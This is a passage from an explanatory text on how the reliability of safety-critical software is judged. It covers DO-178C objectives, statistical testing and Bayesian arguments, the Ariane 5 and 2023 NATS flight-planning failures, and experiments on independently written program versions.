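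Littlewood and Strigini read Daniels and Tudor's conclusion in two ways. It may mean only that regulators accept DO-178B and DO-178C in place of proof that a system meets the 10⁻⁹ limit, which is true but is not evidence of safety. Or it may mean that software developed to the guidance does meet the limit. To support the second reading, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most systems developed this way achieved 10⁻⁹, and that the guidance was the reason. They could then roughly estimate the probability that the guidance will work for the next type of aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini expect that this estimate would almost certainly still leave too high a chance of a catastrophic failure during the type's life, but evidence from testing and operation could then lower that chance.

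The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to each catastrophic condition on each aeroplane type, so nobody can confirm it for one system from that system's own record. If each aeroplane flies about 3,000 hours a year, a type with 500 aeroplanes would need more than 600 years to reach a billion hours. Pooling all the types gives enough hours, since a world fleet of about 27,000 jets would pass a billion in about twelve years. But pooling assumes that the next program will resemble earlier ones, and programs for new aeroplanes tend to be larger and do more.

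It is just as hard to credit the guidance with the safety record, because the same aeroplanes have redundant hardware and trained crews, and their makers have long experience of building flight systems. Any of these might keep a software fault out or prevent it from destroying an aeroplane. The record is good evidence that the guidance and these other safeguards work as a whole, but nobody can measure the guidance's effect separately, because there is no comparable fleet whose developers skipped its objectives.

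The committee that wrote DO-178C made a similar judgement about the record. According to Pothon, DO-178B had balanced effort and the resulting confidence appropriately, so the committee aimed to update it "without raising the bar". The committee also planned to write down the reason for each objective early, which would have helped settle arguments over the new text, but did not finish in time. The reasons appeared in a companion document nearly twenty years after DO-178B.

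### Whether higher levels leave fewer faults

If the objectives work as intended, Level A programs should contain fewer serious faults than Level B programs, other things being equal. Britain's Ministry of Defence made the best-known attempt to compare the two. Before taking delivery of the C-130J Hercules transport aircraft, the ministry decided to have outsiders assess the aircraft's safety-critical software by static analysis, which means examining code without running it (Granville and Harrison, 1998).

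German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, summarised results of such work for CrossTalk, an American defence software magazine. He did not name the aircraft, but Daniels identifies the data as the C-130J's. The systems ranged from anti-skid brakes to automatic flight control, and from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code. German reported that analysts found "no discernible difference" between Level A and Level B code. He took this as a sign that even the most extensive testing does not remove what static analysis finds. The analysts also found surprising amounts of dead code at both levels.

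German's anomaly counts varied far more by programming language:

| Code | Anomalies per thousand lines |
|---|---|
| Worst program in C | 500 |
| Average in Ada | 25 |
| Average in SPARK | 4 |

About 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. If that share held for average Ada code, a program of 100,000 lines would contain 2,500 anomalies, of which 25 would have safety implications. German also found that independent reading of the code, without special tools, uncovered about 60% of the anomalies, which supports the emphasis on having a second person check.

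One of the analysts has disputed German's interpretation of the data. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Daniels (2019) wrote that he had led one of the analysis teams in about 1996 and that most of the software they examined had not yet been through DO-178B verification. He said the C program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines came from a supplier that had never written safety-critical software and had given the job to a single contractor. The official reviewing it for certification rejected it, and another company supplied a replacement. The anomaly counts also covered about seven categories, from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels had given much the same account in 2014, in a thread titled *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*.

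Daniels defends DO-178C in print, so he is not neutral, and he was recalling work more than twenty years old. But he was there, and his detail about the rejected program is damaging because it means that the approval process stopped German's worst case before it entered service. Daniels also notes that Praxis, the British company that owned the SPARK tools, typically got below one defect per thousand lines in software it developed by a similar process. The SPARK program's count of four may therefore mean that the work was unfinished or that the analysts included trivial items, though Lockheed, not Praxis, developed this program.

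In the same discussion, Chapman (2019), who had also worked on the project, asked whether Daniels meant all the code or only the subsystems he and his colleagues had seen, and whether those were the ones German had compared. In a later message, Daniels referred to "the majority" of the software, so some of the programs German compared may have been finished.

German's article would be hard to interpret even without this dispute. It gives no separate figures for Level A and Level B, so a reader cannot tell how large a difference the analysts could have missed. Level A adds little to Level B apart from MC/DC, one check on compiled code and more independence, so a finding of no difference would cast doubt only on those additions. To save money, the analysts examined only Level A and Level B code, so the data cannot show whether the much bigger step from Level D to Level C helps.

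The number of findings per thousand lines depends as much on how analysts count as on which code they choose. Stroud (2026), in *Experience with static analysis*, a talk about software that assessors have already certified, describes the input and output modules of a mature and widely used process-automation system. A static analysis tool reported 2,462 findings, or about 15 per thousand lines. Analysts judged 95 of them significant and merged those into 13 issues, 8 of which called for action, or 0.07 per thousand lines. Comparing the unsorted count for one program with the sorted count for another could therefore show a two-hundredfold difference between programs of equal quality.

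Six of the eight were race conditions, in which the result depends on the timing of two operations. One affected a timer and would occur about once in 20.8 years on a single device, or about every four months across 60 devices. Tests could execute every statement and satisfy MC/DC without triggering it.

A fair comparison between levels would need programs that had completed verification, analysts who did not know each program's level, and a single definition of a fault. It would also have to control for program size and language. German's figures vary so widely by language that a Level B program in SPARK could easily look better than a Level A program in C, regardless of the objectives' effect.

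## Why a deterministic program can still have a failure probability

A deterministic program can have a failure rate because its inputs may arrive at random. Littlewood argued on a mailing list for safety engineers that uncertainty about the inputs makes software failure a random process. Tudor (2015) replied in *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, agreeing that the environment was almost certainly random but maintaining that the software was not and therefore had no "reliability".

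They agree about the facts but disagree about what a failure probability describes. A failure probability describes a program in a particular use, just as the life of a tyre depends on the roads as well as the rubber. A regulator has to decide about the program in a particular plant or aeroplane, and that combination has a failure probability even though, as Tudor rightly says, the text of the program by itself does not.

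### Failure regions and operational profiles

Suppose the valve program has a second fault besides the wrong comparison sign. It stores the temperature in a single byte, which holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a reading of 256 wraps round to 0, 257 becomes 1, and the sensor's maximum of 300 becomes 44. These stored values are all below 150, so the program leaves the valve shut. Its failure region now contains 46 readings: 150 and those from 256 to 300.

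Two plants use the program. In both, the vessel needs water whenever its temperature reaches 150 °C or more, and the program takes one reading each time. At plant A the temperature rises slowly, while at plant B a fast reaction sometimes drives it very high.

| Reading when water is needed | Does the valve open? | Share of demands, plant A | Share of demands, plant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | no | 0.20% | 0.01% |
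| 151 to 255 | yes | 99.79% | 96.99% |
| 256 to 300 | no | 0.01% | 3.00% |

The pfd is the total share of demands that fall in the failure region:

- plant A: 0.0020 + 0.0001 = 0.0021
- plant B: 0.0001 + 0.0300 = 0.0301

The failure region covers nearly a third of the readings at which the vessel needs water, but that fraction doesn't affect either result. With one demand a month, plant A would see a failure about once in 40 years and plant B about once in three. An engineer who counted faults would report the same improvement at both plants after the comparison sign was corrected, but the correction would cut the pfd at plant A from 0.0021 to 0.0001 and barely change it at plant B.

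Ladkin and Littlewood define a function that equals 1 when the program's output is correct and 0 when it is wrong. The function depends only on the input, which expresses their idea that software failures are systematic. If the inputs arrive at random, the sequence of ones and zeros is random too, even though each input determines whether the result is 1 or 0.

### Separate demands and continuous running

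Adding up the shares gives the pfd, but to estimate a pfd from a record of tests, engineers also need a model of how one demand relates to the next. The usual model for functions that act on demand is the Bernoulli process, which also describes repeated coin tosses. It assumes that each demand ends in success or failure, that the probability of failure is the same for every demand, and that the result of one demand doesn't affect another.

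In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) gives the example of a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Its only input is a line that signals an abnormal state. If the line stays "high" for a set time, the device must issue a shutdown command, after which it resets all its memory to zero. Each trial therefore has a known starting state, a trigger and an outcome. A shutdown command without a trigger would also be a failure, but it could happen at any moment, so Ladkin leaves it to a separate analysis in continuous time.

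Littlewood and Strigini, who have long worked with the nuclear industry, consider the model reasonable for such systems. Demands are rare, and a device that last acted a year ago is unlikely to be affected by that earlier action.

Software that stores earlier inputs can still fit the Bernoulli model. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a safety function that acts when a temperature rises too fast, which it can detect only by storing previous readings. They split it into one part that calculates the rate of rise and another that responds when the rate is too high. The second part needs no memory, so its responses can be modelled as Bernoulli trials. Another way to fit the model is to treat all inputs between one reset and the next as a single long input.

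For functions that run all the time, engineers use the Poisson process, which is the same idea in continuous time. In this model, failures occur at a constant average rate λ, and the number in one period does not depend on what happened in any other. The probability of running for time t without failure is therefore e^(−λt), the same formula used for hardware parts.

For functions that act on demand, the SIL limits in IEC 61508 apply to the average probability that the function is *unavailable* when a demand arrives. Anyone who compares a program's pfd with those limits is applying them to a slightly different quantity. If a valve sticks once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, a stuck valve goes unnoticed for about six months, so the function is unavailable about 1% of the time. The program with the wrong sign is always available, but it gives the wrong answer. *Qualitative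 Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* separates the two cases, and *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation* concludes that software which resets between well-spaced demands would score zero on the standard's measure, however often it failed. For continuous functions, the standard limits the Poisson rate itself, so the quantities match.

### The dispute over Bernoulli trials

Daniels and Tudor (2022) called the use of a Bernoulli process to model software failures "fundamentally flawed". Ladkin published a reply the same year, and so did Littlewood and Strigini. Littlewood and Strigini sorted the objections into three groups: people misusing a method, models that do not fit the system, and too little evidence for the claim. Only a poor fit between model and system would be a reason to reject the model, and then only for that system.

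Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter every time it runs. After 65,535 correct runs, the counter is full. On the next run, it wraps round to zero and the program gives a wrong output. A tester who had watched all the earlier runs would have been confident in the program just before it failed.

Ladkin replies that these runs were never Bernoulli trials. Each run changes the counter for the next, so the runs are not independent, and Daniels and Tudor never define what counts as a trial or what state it starts from. He is right about the mathematics. But their example shows how easily a tester could mistake dependent runs for independent ones, since nobody can see the counter from outside. Test results alone cannot rule out this mistake, so somebody has to examine the design and confirm that the program resets. The two sides disagree less than they appear to,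 because Daniels and Tudor accept that the Bernoulli assumption might hold for a software interlock with no internal state, and Ladkin's reactor device almost fits that description because it clears its memory after every use.

The counter program can also fit the model if testers choose a longer trial, lasting from one restart to the next, because every trial then begins in the same state. Suppose the program runs once a minute, so the counter wraps after about 45 days. The failure will never occur at a plant that restarts its computer every month, but it will occur eight times a year at one that restarts it once a year. The operational profile then includes the time between restarts as well as the temperature.

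Daniels and Tudor also object that running a million copies of a program for an hour each is not the same as running one copy for a million hours, although the statistical calculation is the same for both. Ladkin disagrees and considers a million trials on one copy equivalent to one trial on each of a million copies. That is true of trials that start from a reset, but the original objection was about hours, and for hours it is a reasonable one. The counter program would succeed in a million one-hour runs but fail within seven weeks if one copy ran continuously. Hours from many short runs are good evidence about long runs only if the engineers can show that nothing builds up in the program's memory.

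Another of Daniels and Tudor's programs cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. They write that observers would have had "a high degree of confidence" in the software. Ladkin answers that the date is an input, so every future date lies outside the record, and that no statistical model justifies confidence about inputs outside the observed profile. Littlewood and Strigini call it a textbook mistake not to sample all the dates on which the system will be used.

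Even if dates had been irrelevant, 35,040 hours without a failure would have shown, at 95% confidence, only that the mean time between failures was at least about 11,700 hours, or 16 months, which is far from showing that the program was correct.

Testers could have set the program's clock themselves. If they had drawn dates at random from a four-year cycle, each test would have had one chance in 1,461 of landing on 29 February, and a series of 4,600 tests would have exposed the fault about 96% of the time. Averaged over four years, the program's pfd is about 0.0007, which is low enough for many safety functions. But the average doesn't show that the failures all fall on one day, when every demand fails in every plant that uses the program.

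Software can depend on inputs that its developers don't know about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe developers who assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working. Ladkin recounts a similar trial at sea, in which jamming disabled a ship's radar. The maker said the radar did not use GPS, but a supplier had built GPS timing into one small component. Statistics cannot reveal such an input if it stays constant throughout the record. Ladkin treats this as a practical problem that assessors have to solve before they start counting, and adds that unexamined dependencies undermine other kinds of evidence too.

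Hidden features such as the Excel flight simulator fit the model if users trigger them by accident, because accidental keystrokes occur with some frequency. The objection still holds for malicious code, because an attacker can choose when to trigger it, and Ladkin grants that such non-random triggers are difficult to model.

Both sides agree that software's record in one use may not apply to another. Daniels and Tudor give the Ariane 5 failure as an example. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the operational profile, meaning the distribution of inputs, be identical in the old and new uses, not merely similar. They give the example of software that a particular combination of inputs switches into a maintenance mode, in which it no longer does its job. If that combination never arose in the old use but occasionally arises in the new one, the software will occasionally fail, even though the two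 profiles are otherwise the same.

The rule is stricter than is mathematically necessary. If the new use differs from the old in one demand in 10,000, the pfd can rise by at most 0.0001, even if the program fails on all of those demands. That increase would hardly matter at SIL 1, where the limit is 0.1, but it would equal the entire SIL 4 limit of 0.0001.

The owner of an operating-system log has to show that the old applications are a fair sample of what the new one will do, which is difficult. Ladkin and Littlewood suggest a stricter condition for an operating system, that exactly the same set of input sequences would have to occur again, and Ladkin (2015) repeats it in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. Sampling does not need this, just as a pollster who questions a thousand people needs them to be a fair sample of the voters but does not need them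 to be the only ones who vote. Even a standard starting state can be hard to establish for an operating system. Ladkin reports that the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to supply a seed for random numbers, so something from the previous run can carry over into the next.

Daniels and Tudor also cite the clustering of faults, but Ladkin rightly sees no connection between that and the Bernoulli model.

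The counter and leap-year examples are good warnings against careless use, but they do not show that the method fails when its conditions hold. Ladkin also points to a drawback of abandoning the method. A colleague's company makes software-based sensors for industrial plants, and the sensors have not failed for software reasons in decades. The company wrote the software before IEC 61508 existed, so on Ladkin's reading the standard would require the company to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety application. The rewrite would replace a program that has a long record with one that has none and might contain new faults.

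### How many tests without a failure

The arithmetic behind failure-free testing is short. If a program's pfd is p, the chance that it passes one test is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose a small probability α that they are willing to accept of being fooled by a program that only just misses the target. They then need enough tests to make

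(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α, which gives n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p).

For a target of p = 0.001 and α = 0.01, this is −4.605 / −0.0010005, or 4,603 tests. A program that fails once in a thousand demands would pass all of them only one time in a hundred. Engineers describe this as 99% confidence that the pfd is below 0.001. At 95% confidence, 2,995 tests are enough. When p is small, the number of tests needed is very close to 4.6/p for 99% confidence and 3/p for 95%.

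Ladkin and Littlewood explain 99% confidence as a chance of more than 99 in 100 that the claim is true. The formula instead calculates the chance of passing the tests given an assumed pfd. To get from that to the chance that the claim is true, testers also have to state how likely they considered each pfd before testing. If they considered every pfd from 0 to 1 equally likely, they need almost the same number of tests, 4,602 instead of 4,603. But that starting belief is very pessimistic for a carefully developed program, because it implies a 50% chance that the program fails on more than half of all demands.

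The tests have to resemble real demands and occur in the same proportions. Boundary tests are good for finding the valve program's wrong sign, but they would give a misleading pfd because they try 150 °C far too often. Testers also have to recognise every failure. If their checking tool caught only half the failures, regardless of type, running twice as many tests would compensate. But if the tool contained the same wrong comparison sign as the program, it would accept every failure at 150 °C, and no number of tests would help. One failure can also mask another. If a power supply cut out just as the program produced a wrong answer, the engineers would record only the power cut.

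A test record that includes a failure can still support a reliability claim, although Daniels and Tudor say that the models require a failure-free record and that testers who observe a failure have to start again. One failure in about 6,640 tests supports the same claim as none in 4,603, as long as nobody changes the program. In safety work, somebody nearly always changes it, because few engineers would leave a known dangerous fault in place to preserve an experiment, and the corrected program is a new one. Daniels and Tudor rightly distinguish a program that ran for 10,000 hours without failing from one that failed ten times in that period and was corrected each time. Neither program has a known fault at the end, but the second one's history is a good reason to expect more faults.

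### The table in IEC 61508

The advisory table in Part 7 of IEC 61508 gives rounded results from this formula. Each SIL covers a tenfold range of pfd, and the table uses the lower, stricter limit. Ladkin and Littlewood's table uses the upper limit, so it requires a tenth as many demands for the same SIL. The figures below are for functions that act on demand, at 99% confidence.

| Level | Range of pfd | IEC 61508 table | Ladkin and Littlewood |
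|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 460 | 46 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 4,600 | 460 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 46,000 | 4,600 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 460,000 | 46,000 |

The less strict end of a level's range is enough to show that a pfd lies below the limit for that level. There is still a case for the standard's extra factor of ten, because the limit applies to the whole safety function, including the sensor and the valve, and a program that only just met it would leave no allowance for them. Going beyond the strict end of SIL 4 would not support a stronger claim, because the standard allows no claim better than one failure in 100,000 demands or in a billion hours.

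Littlewood and Strigini criticise the table for attaching its confidence levels to two-sided ranges, when users only want to know that the pfd is below some value. The table's numbers are correct for an upper limit. At 95% confidence it gives 3/p demands, whereas a two-sided range would need about 3.7/p.

Daniels and Tudor reprint one incorrect entry without comment. For a continuous function at SIL 1, it gives 4.6 × 10⁵ hours for 99% confidence, less than the 3 × 10⁶ hours given for 95%. Higher confidence requires a longer record, so these cannot both be right. The strict end of SIL 1 is one failure in a million hours, for which the formula gives 4.6 × 10⁶ hours at 99% confidence. An assessor should use that figure, whether the error is in the standard or in the reprint.

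### From Sizewell B to a billion hours

The best example of this kind of testing comes from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the software-based primary system that shuts down its reactor needed a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻³. The target was this modest because the station had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system. Engineers eventually used statistical testing to show with high confidence that the software met the target.

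By the formula, a target pfd of 10⁻³ requires 4,603 failure-free tests for 99% confidence. At one minute per test, one rig would finish in a little over three days. For a pfd of 10⁻⁵, the same rig would need about 320 days, though several rigs could share the work. Preparing realistic demands and checking the answers would probably take far longer than running the tests. Still, Sizewell B shows that deterministic software in a nuclear reactor can have a measured limit on its pfd. Daniels and Tudor do not discuss this case.

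Aviation's target of a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour is too low to demonstrate by running the software. Demonstrating it at 99% confidence would take 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years on one aeroplane. If the software changed during that time, the earlier hours might no longer count.

Two papers from 1993 established this limit. Daniels and Tudor cite Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for the very large number of hours required. They also quote Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, which concluded that even developers who achieved such reliability would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. Littlewood and Strigini did not expect better mathematics to change this. They noted that aviation authorities used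 other grounds to decide whether a system was good enough, and they judged that this approach fell "far short of providing the assurance needed".

A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could complete 4.6 billion simulated hours in about six months. But the engineers would also have to know that the simulation contains every dangerous situation in its true proportion, including those that arise once in a billion hours, and they would have no records to check this against.

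In the message that Tudor was answering, Littlewood picked out the words "at the level required for this purpose" from the DO-178 guidance's rejection of the available methods. He suspected this wording meant that the industry could measure software reliability but chose not to, because the results would fall well short of the target. From Boeing's accident statistics, he inferred that the critical computers on the Airbus A320 and similar aeroplanes had demonstrated a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour over hundreds of millions of hours. The true rate may be much lower, but a record of that length cannot support a stronger claim, even if it contains no failures.

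Everyone in the 2022 dispute accepts that testing cannot demonstrate 10⁻⁹ before an aeroplane enters service, but they disagree about what this implies for less demanding targets. Littlewood and Strigini complain that Daniels and Tudor use a limit on the most demanding targets to discredit statistical evidence in general, although many safety systems have targets closer to Sizewell B's.

### Counting the chance that a program has no faults

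The formula does not account for how carefully a program was developed. A program from an unknown contractor and one that a team has proved correct mathematically both need 4,603 tests. Few assessors would consider the two equally likely to fail after passing, and they can include that judgement in the calculation.

A program may have no faults, in which case its pfd is zero however long it runs. Proof, review and disciplined development can make this more likely, though seldom certain, so engineers can state a probability that the program is fault-free. Littlewood proposed the idea of a "possibly perfect" program in 1998. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) applied it to systems with two different channels, one of which might be perfect. Daniels and Tudor cite the 2012 work with some approval.

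Suppose tests have shown that a complicated first channel fails on one demand in 1,000, and that engineers put the chance of any fault in a much simpler second channel at one in 100. At worst, a faulty second channel would fail on every demand that defeats the first. The chance that both fail on the next demand is then at most

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

Multiplying the two channels' probabilities of failure on demand would require the channels to fail independently, which is hard to establish. Here the second number is instead the probability that the second channel contains any fault, which does not depend on which demand arrives. Engineers must still make sure that their doubts about the two channels are unrelated. If both channels were built from the same unclear specification, a fault in one would be a reason to expect more problems in the other.

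The same idea can strengthen the evidence from testing a single program. Bayesian inference, a method for revising a belief in light of evidence, normally requires engineers to say how likely they consider every possible pfd, which few could do honestly. With conservative Bayesian inference, they might state only a 90% probability that the program is fault-free, and the method uses the most pessimistic assumption about the remaining 10%. Ladkin and Littlewood mention work by Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) that combines test results with evidence of fault-freeness in this way.

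Suppose such a program passes 1,000 realistic tests. If it had a fault that caused frequent failures, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it. If it had a fault that almost never caused a failure, the fault would hardly matter. The worst case lies between these, at a pfd of about 0.00104. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. A program with this pfd would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.354.
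2. Before testing, the chance of a faulty program that would pass is 0.1 × 0.354 = 0.0354. The chance of a fault-free program, which is certain to pass, is 0.9.
3. After the tests, the chance that the program is faulty is 0.0354 / (0.9 + 0.0354) = 0.038.
4. The chance that it fails on the next demand is 0.038 × 0.00104, or about 0.00004.

No other assumption about the 10% gives a higher answer. An engineer who began by treating every pfd as equally likely would get about 0.001 from the same tests, which is 25 times worse. The result depends heavily on the starting belief:

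| Belief before testing that the program is fault-free | Highest chance of failure on the next demand after 1,000 passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00028 |
| 90% | 0.000039 |
| 99% | 0.0000037 |

This method gives no useful limit unless the engineers state a probability that the program is fault-free. If they start from 99%, about 3.7 million hours without a failure bring the chance of failure in the next hour down to 10⁻⁹. The earlier formula requires 4.6 billion hours. A fleet of 500 aeroplanes, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would reach 3.7 million hours in two and a half years. The resulting claim is weaker than the earlier formula's, because it concerns an average over what the engineers believe rather than a limit on the true rate that holds with 99% confidence. The method also does not help before the first passenger flight, because no test programme flies for millions of hours. With 3,000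 hours of testing, it gives only about 10⁻⁶ per hour.

A belief of 99% also leaves up to a 1% chance that the program contains a fault that will eventually cause a failure. The FAA's budget allows for a hundred catastrophic conditions on each type of aeroplane. If each condition depended on a different program with a 1% chance of such a fault, about one of the hundred programs would be expected to contain one. This is consistent with what Littlewood and Strigini expected of process evidence alone. Hours in service reduce the risk, but passengers are exposed to it while those hours accumulate.

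The method's result is only as reliable as the belief engineers put into it, and they cannot obtain 99% by counting the objectives a team has met. They could look at the record of earlier programs from the same process. The testing formula applies here too, with programs in place of demands. To be 95% confident that fewer than one program in 100 contains a serious fault, they would need 299 comparable programs in which nobody had found one, each used enough for a fault to have shown. Littlewood and Strigini's letter also cites a 2020 paper by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues on how much of an old system's record can carry over to a replacement that its developers believe is better. That may be the more pressing question for companies that update their software every year.

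## Identical copies and independently written versions

In the thrust reverser's fault tree, adding a second channel increased the reliability of the hardware but not of the software, because both channels ran the same program and any input that makes one copy fail also makes the other fail.

Separate sensors can help a little. If two copies of the valve program read different thermometers, one may receive 150 °C and the other 151 °C, and the second copy opens the valve. This helps with the wrong comparison sign because that fault causes a failure only at 150 °C. It helps almost not at all with the program's other fault, which keeps the valve shut at every reading from 256 to 300 °C.

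### Ariane 5

Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which used motion sensors and its own computer to track which way the rocket was pointing. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. The main computer used the active unit and would switch to the standby if the active one failed.

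The fault was in code that aligned the sensors before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this code kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could resume without realigning the sensors, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature had been useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the developers kept it, apparently because they thought it unwise to change software that worked.

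The failure then went as follows:

1. Horizontal velocity built up five times faster than on Ariane 4, and one value in the alignment code rose with it.
2. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off the value was too large, and the standby unit's processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not complete an operation.
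3. No code protected this conversion, so the unit did what its specification required after any exception. It reported a failure, stored the details and shut down its processor.
4. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed for the same reason.
5. The main computer had no working unit to switch to, and it read the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data.
6. It swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply, aerodynamic forces broke it up, and its self-destruct system fired.

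The developers had looked for this kind of error and found seven variables that could cause it. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the value that caused the loss, this was true on Ariane 4, but nobody appears to have checked it against the new rocket's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

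The Board considered the shutdown as serious as the overflow. Stopping a processor makes sense if its hardware has broken and a healthy spare can take over. Here the rule switched off "two still healthy critical units of equipment". The Board blamed a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures", in which people assumed software was correct until it was shown to be faulty. It recommended treating software as faulty until shown to be correct. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised that a detected fault would no longer shut down the processor, and that engineers would review how the rocket handled double failures.

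A second, independently written program might have saved the rocket if its programmers had happened to store the value in a larger variable. But they would have worked from the same specification, which omitted the new trajectory and required a shutdown after any exception. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, argued that the real causes were mistakes in requirements and system design, and that it was inappropriate to blame the software engineers. If so, a second programming team would have been a poor remedy.

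### Two flight-planning computers in 2023

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped both computers that processed flight plans for NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) commissioned an independent panel, whose findings appear in the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024).

The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, had added extra waypoints to it, as it normally does. The NATS program had to find where the route entered and left British airspace. It found the entry point, then rejected two possible exit points because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained a DVL, but it was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program treated the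 two as the same waypoint, which put the flight's exit from British airspace long before its entry.

The program raised an exception and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from the controllers. The secondary computer took over, received the same plan and also disconnected itself. Both were out of service about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 or so in a busy hour, and automatic processing did not resume for almost six hours. The failure affected more than 700,000 people, and the panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

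The two computers stood in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, and ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the secondary was mainly meant to cover hardware failures. The failure closely resembled Ariane's, except that stopping was a much safer response here. Controllers received no false data, and nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, though passengers and airlines bore the cost of the disruption.

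NATS uses different software in its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but said that cost was the main obstacle to doing so more widely. The panel recommended that NATS review this policy. A cheaper remedy was to avoid passing the secondary computer a plan that had just stopped the primary, and the supplier agreed, with hindsight, that the system should have been designed this way.

According to an addendum to the review, NATS found in June 2024 that the 2018 edition of the program would have kept running. It had the same gap in its search for an exit point, but a separate check would have detected that the result was invalid and sent the plan to a person while the program processed other plans. The supplier dropped this check when it rewrote the software in 2021. A standby computer still running the old edition could have kept working that morning, though it would have lacked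 the changes NATS wanted from the rewrite.

According to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Aviation, Department for Transport* (2026), the organisations concerned have completed 32 of the review's 34 recommendations or made them part of their normal work. The other two remain open until NATS supplies more evidence.

### Programs from separate teams

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and all the versions run on the same input. With three versions, a voting device takes the majority answer. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and gives cost as the main obstacle, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. The article adds that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have begun to experiment with the idea again. Versions from one model may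 be less independent than versions from separate teams, because they all come from the same training.

Two versions are enough when a system can stop safely. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. The crew could still land safely after that. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways set signals to red when its two programs disagreed. A flight control system has to keep working, so it needs either a majority vote among at least three versions or some other backup.

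The case for high reliability rested on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. An earlier experiment had already used the specification and exposed its ambiguities. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests.

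Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust. Six programs never failed, and 23, including those six, passed more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those.

Some programs would fail on the same test by chance. Knight and Leveson used each program's observed failure rate to calculate how often two or more would do so if the failures were independent. The result was about 126 tests in a million, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed number, 1,255, is 100.5 standard deviations higher, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

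Many of the coincident failures involved one program from each university, so attending the same university does not explain them. Inexperience does not explain them either, because the student with the most experience of real-time programming, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other students' programs.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

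Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each team has a 10% chance of getting any hard input wrong, and that nobody gets the rest wrong. Each program then fails on 0.001 of inputs on average. If the programs failed independently, two of them would fail together on

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

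of inputs. But both can fail only on a hard input, so the true figure is

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001,

which is a hundred times higher.

Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a particular input. The chance that two such programs both fail on a random input is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. Multiplying the two programs' average failure probabilities therefore gives the right answer only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard, which is true of few real problems. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

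Two of the shared mistakes show how this happens. The specification required programs to compare angles, but four students compared their cosines instead. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but the cosine changes very little for angles near zero. It is 0.99996 at half a degree and 0.99985 at one degree, so a computer with limited precision can treat different angles as equal. The other mistake involved three points on a straight line, which form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, depending on their order. More than one student handled only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that could account for the shared faults.

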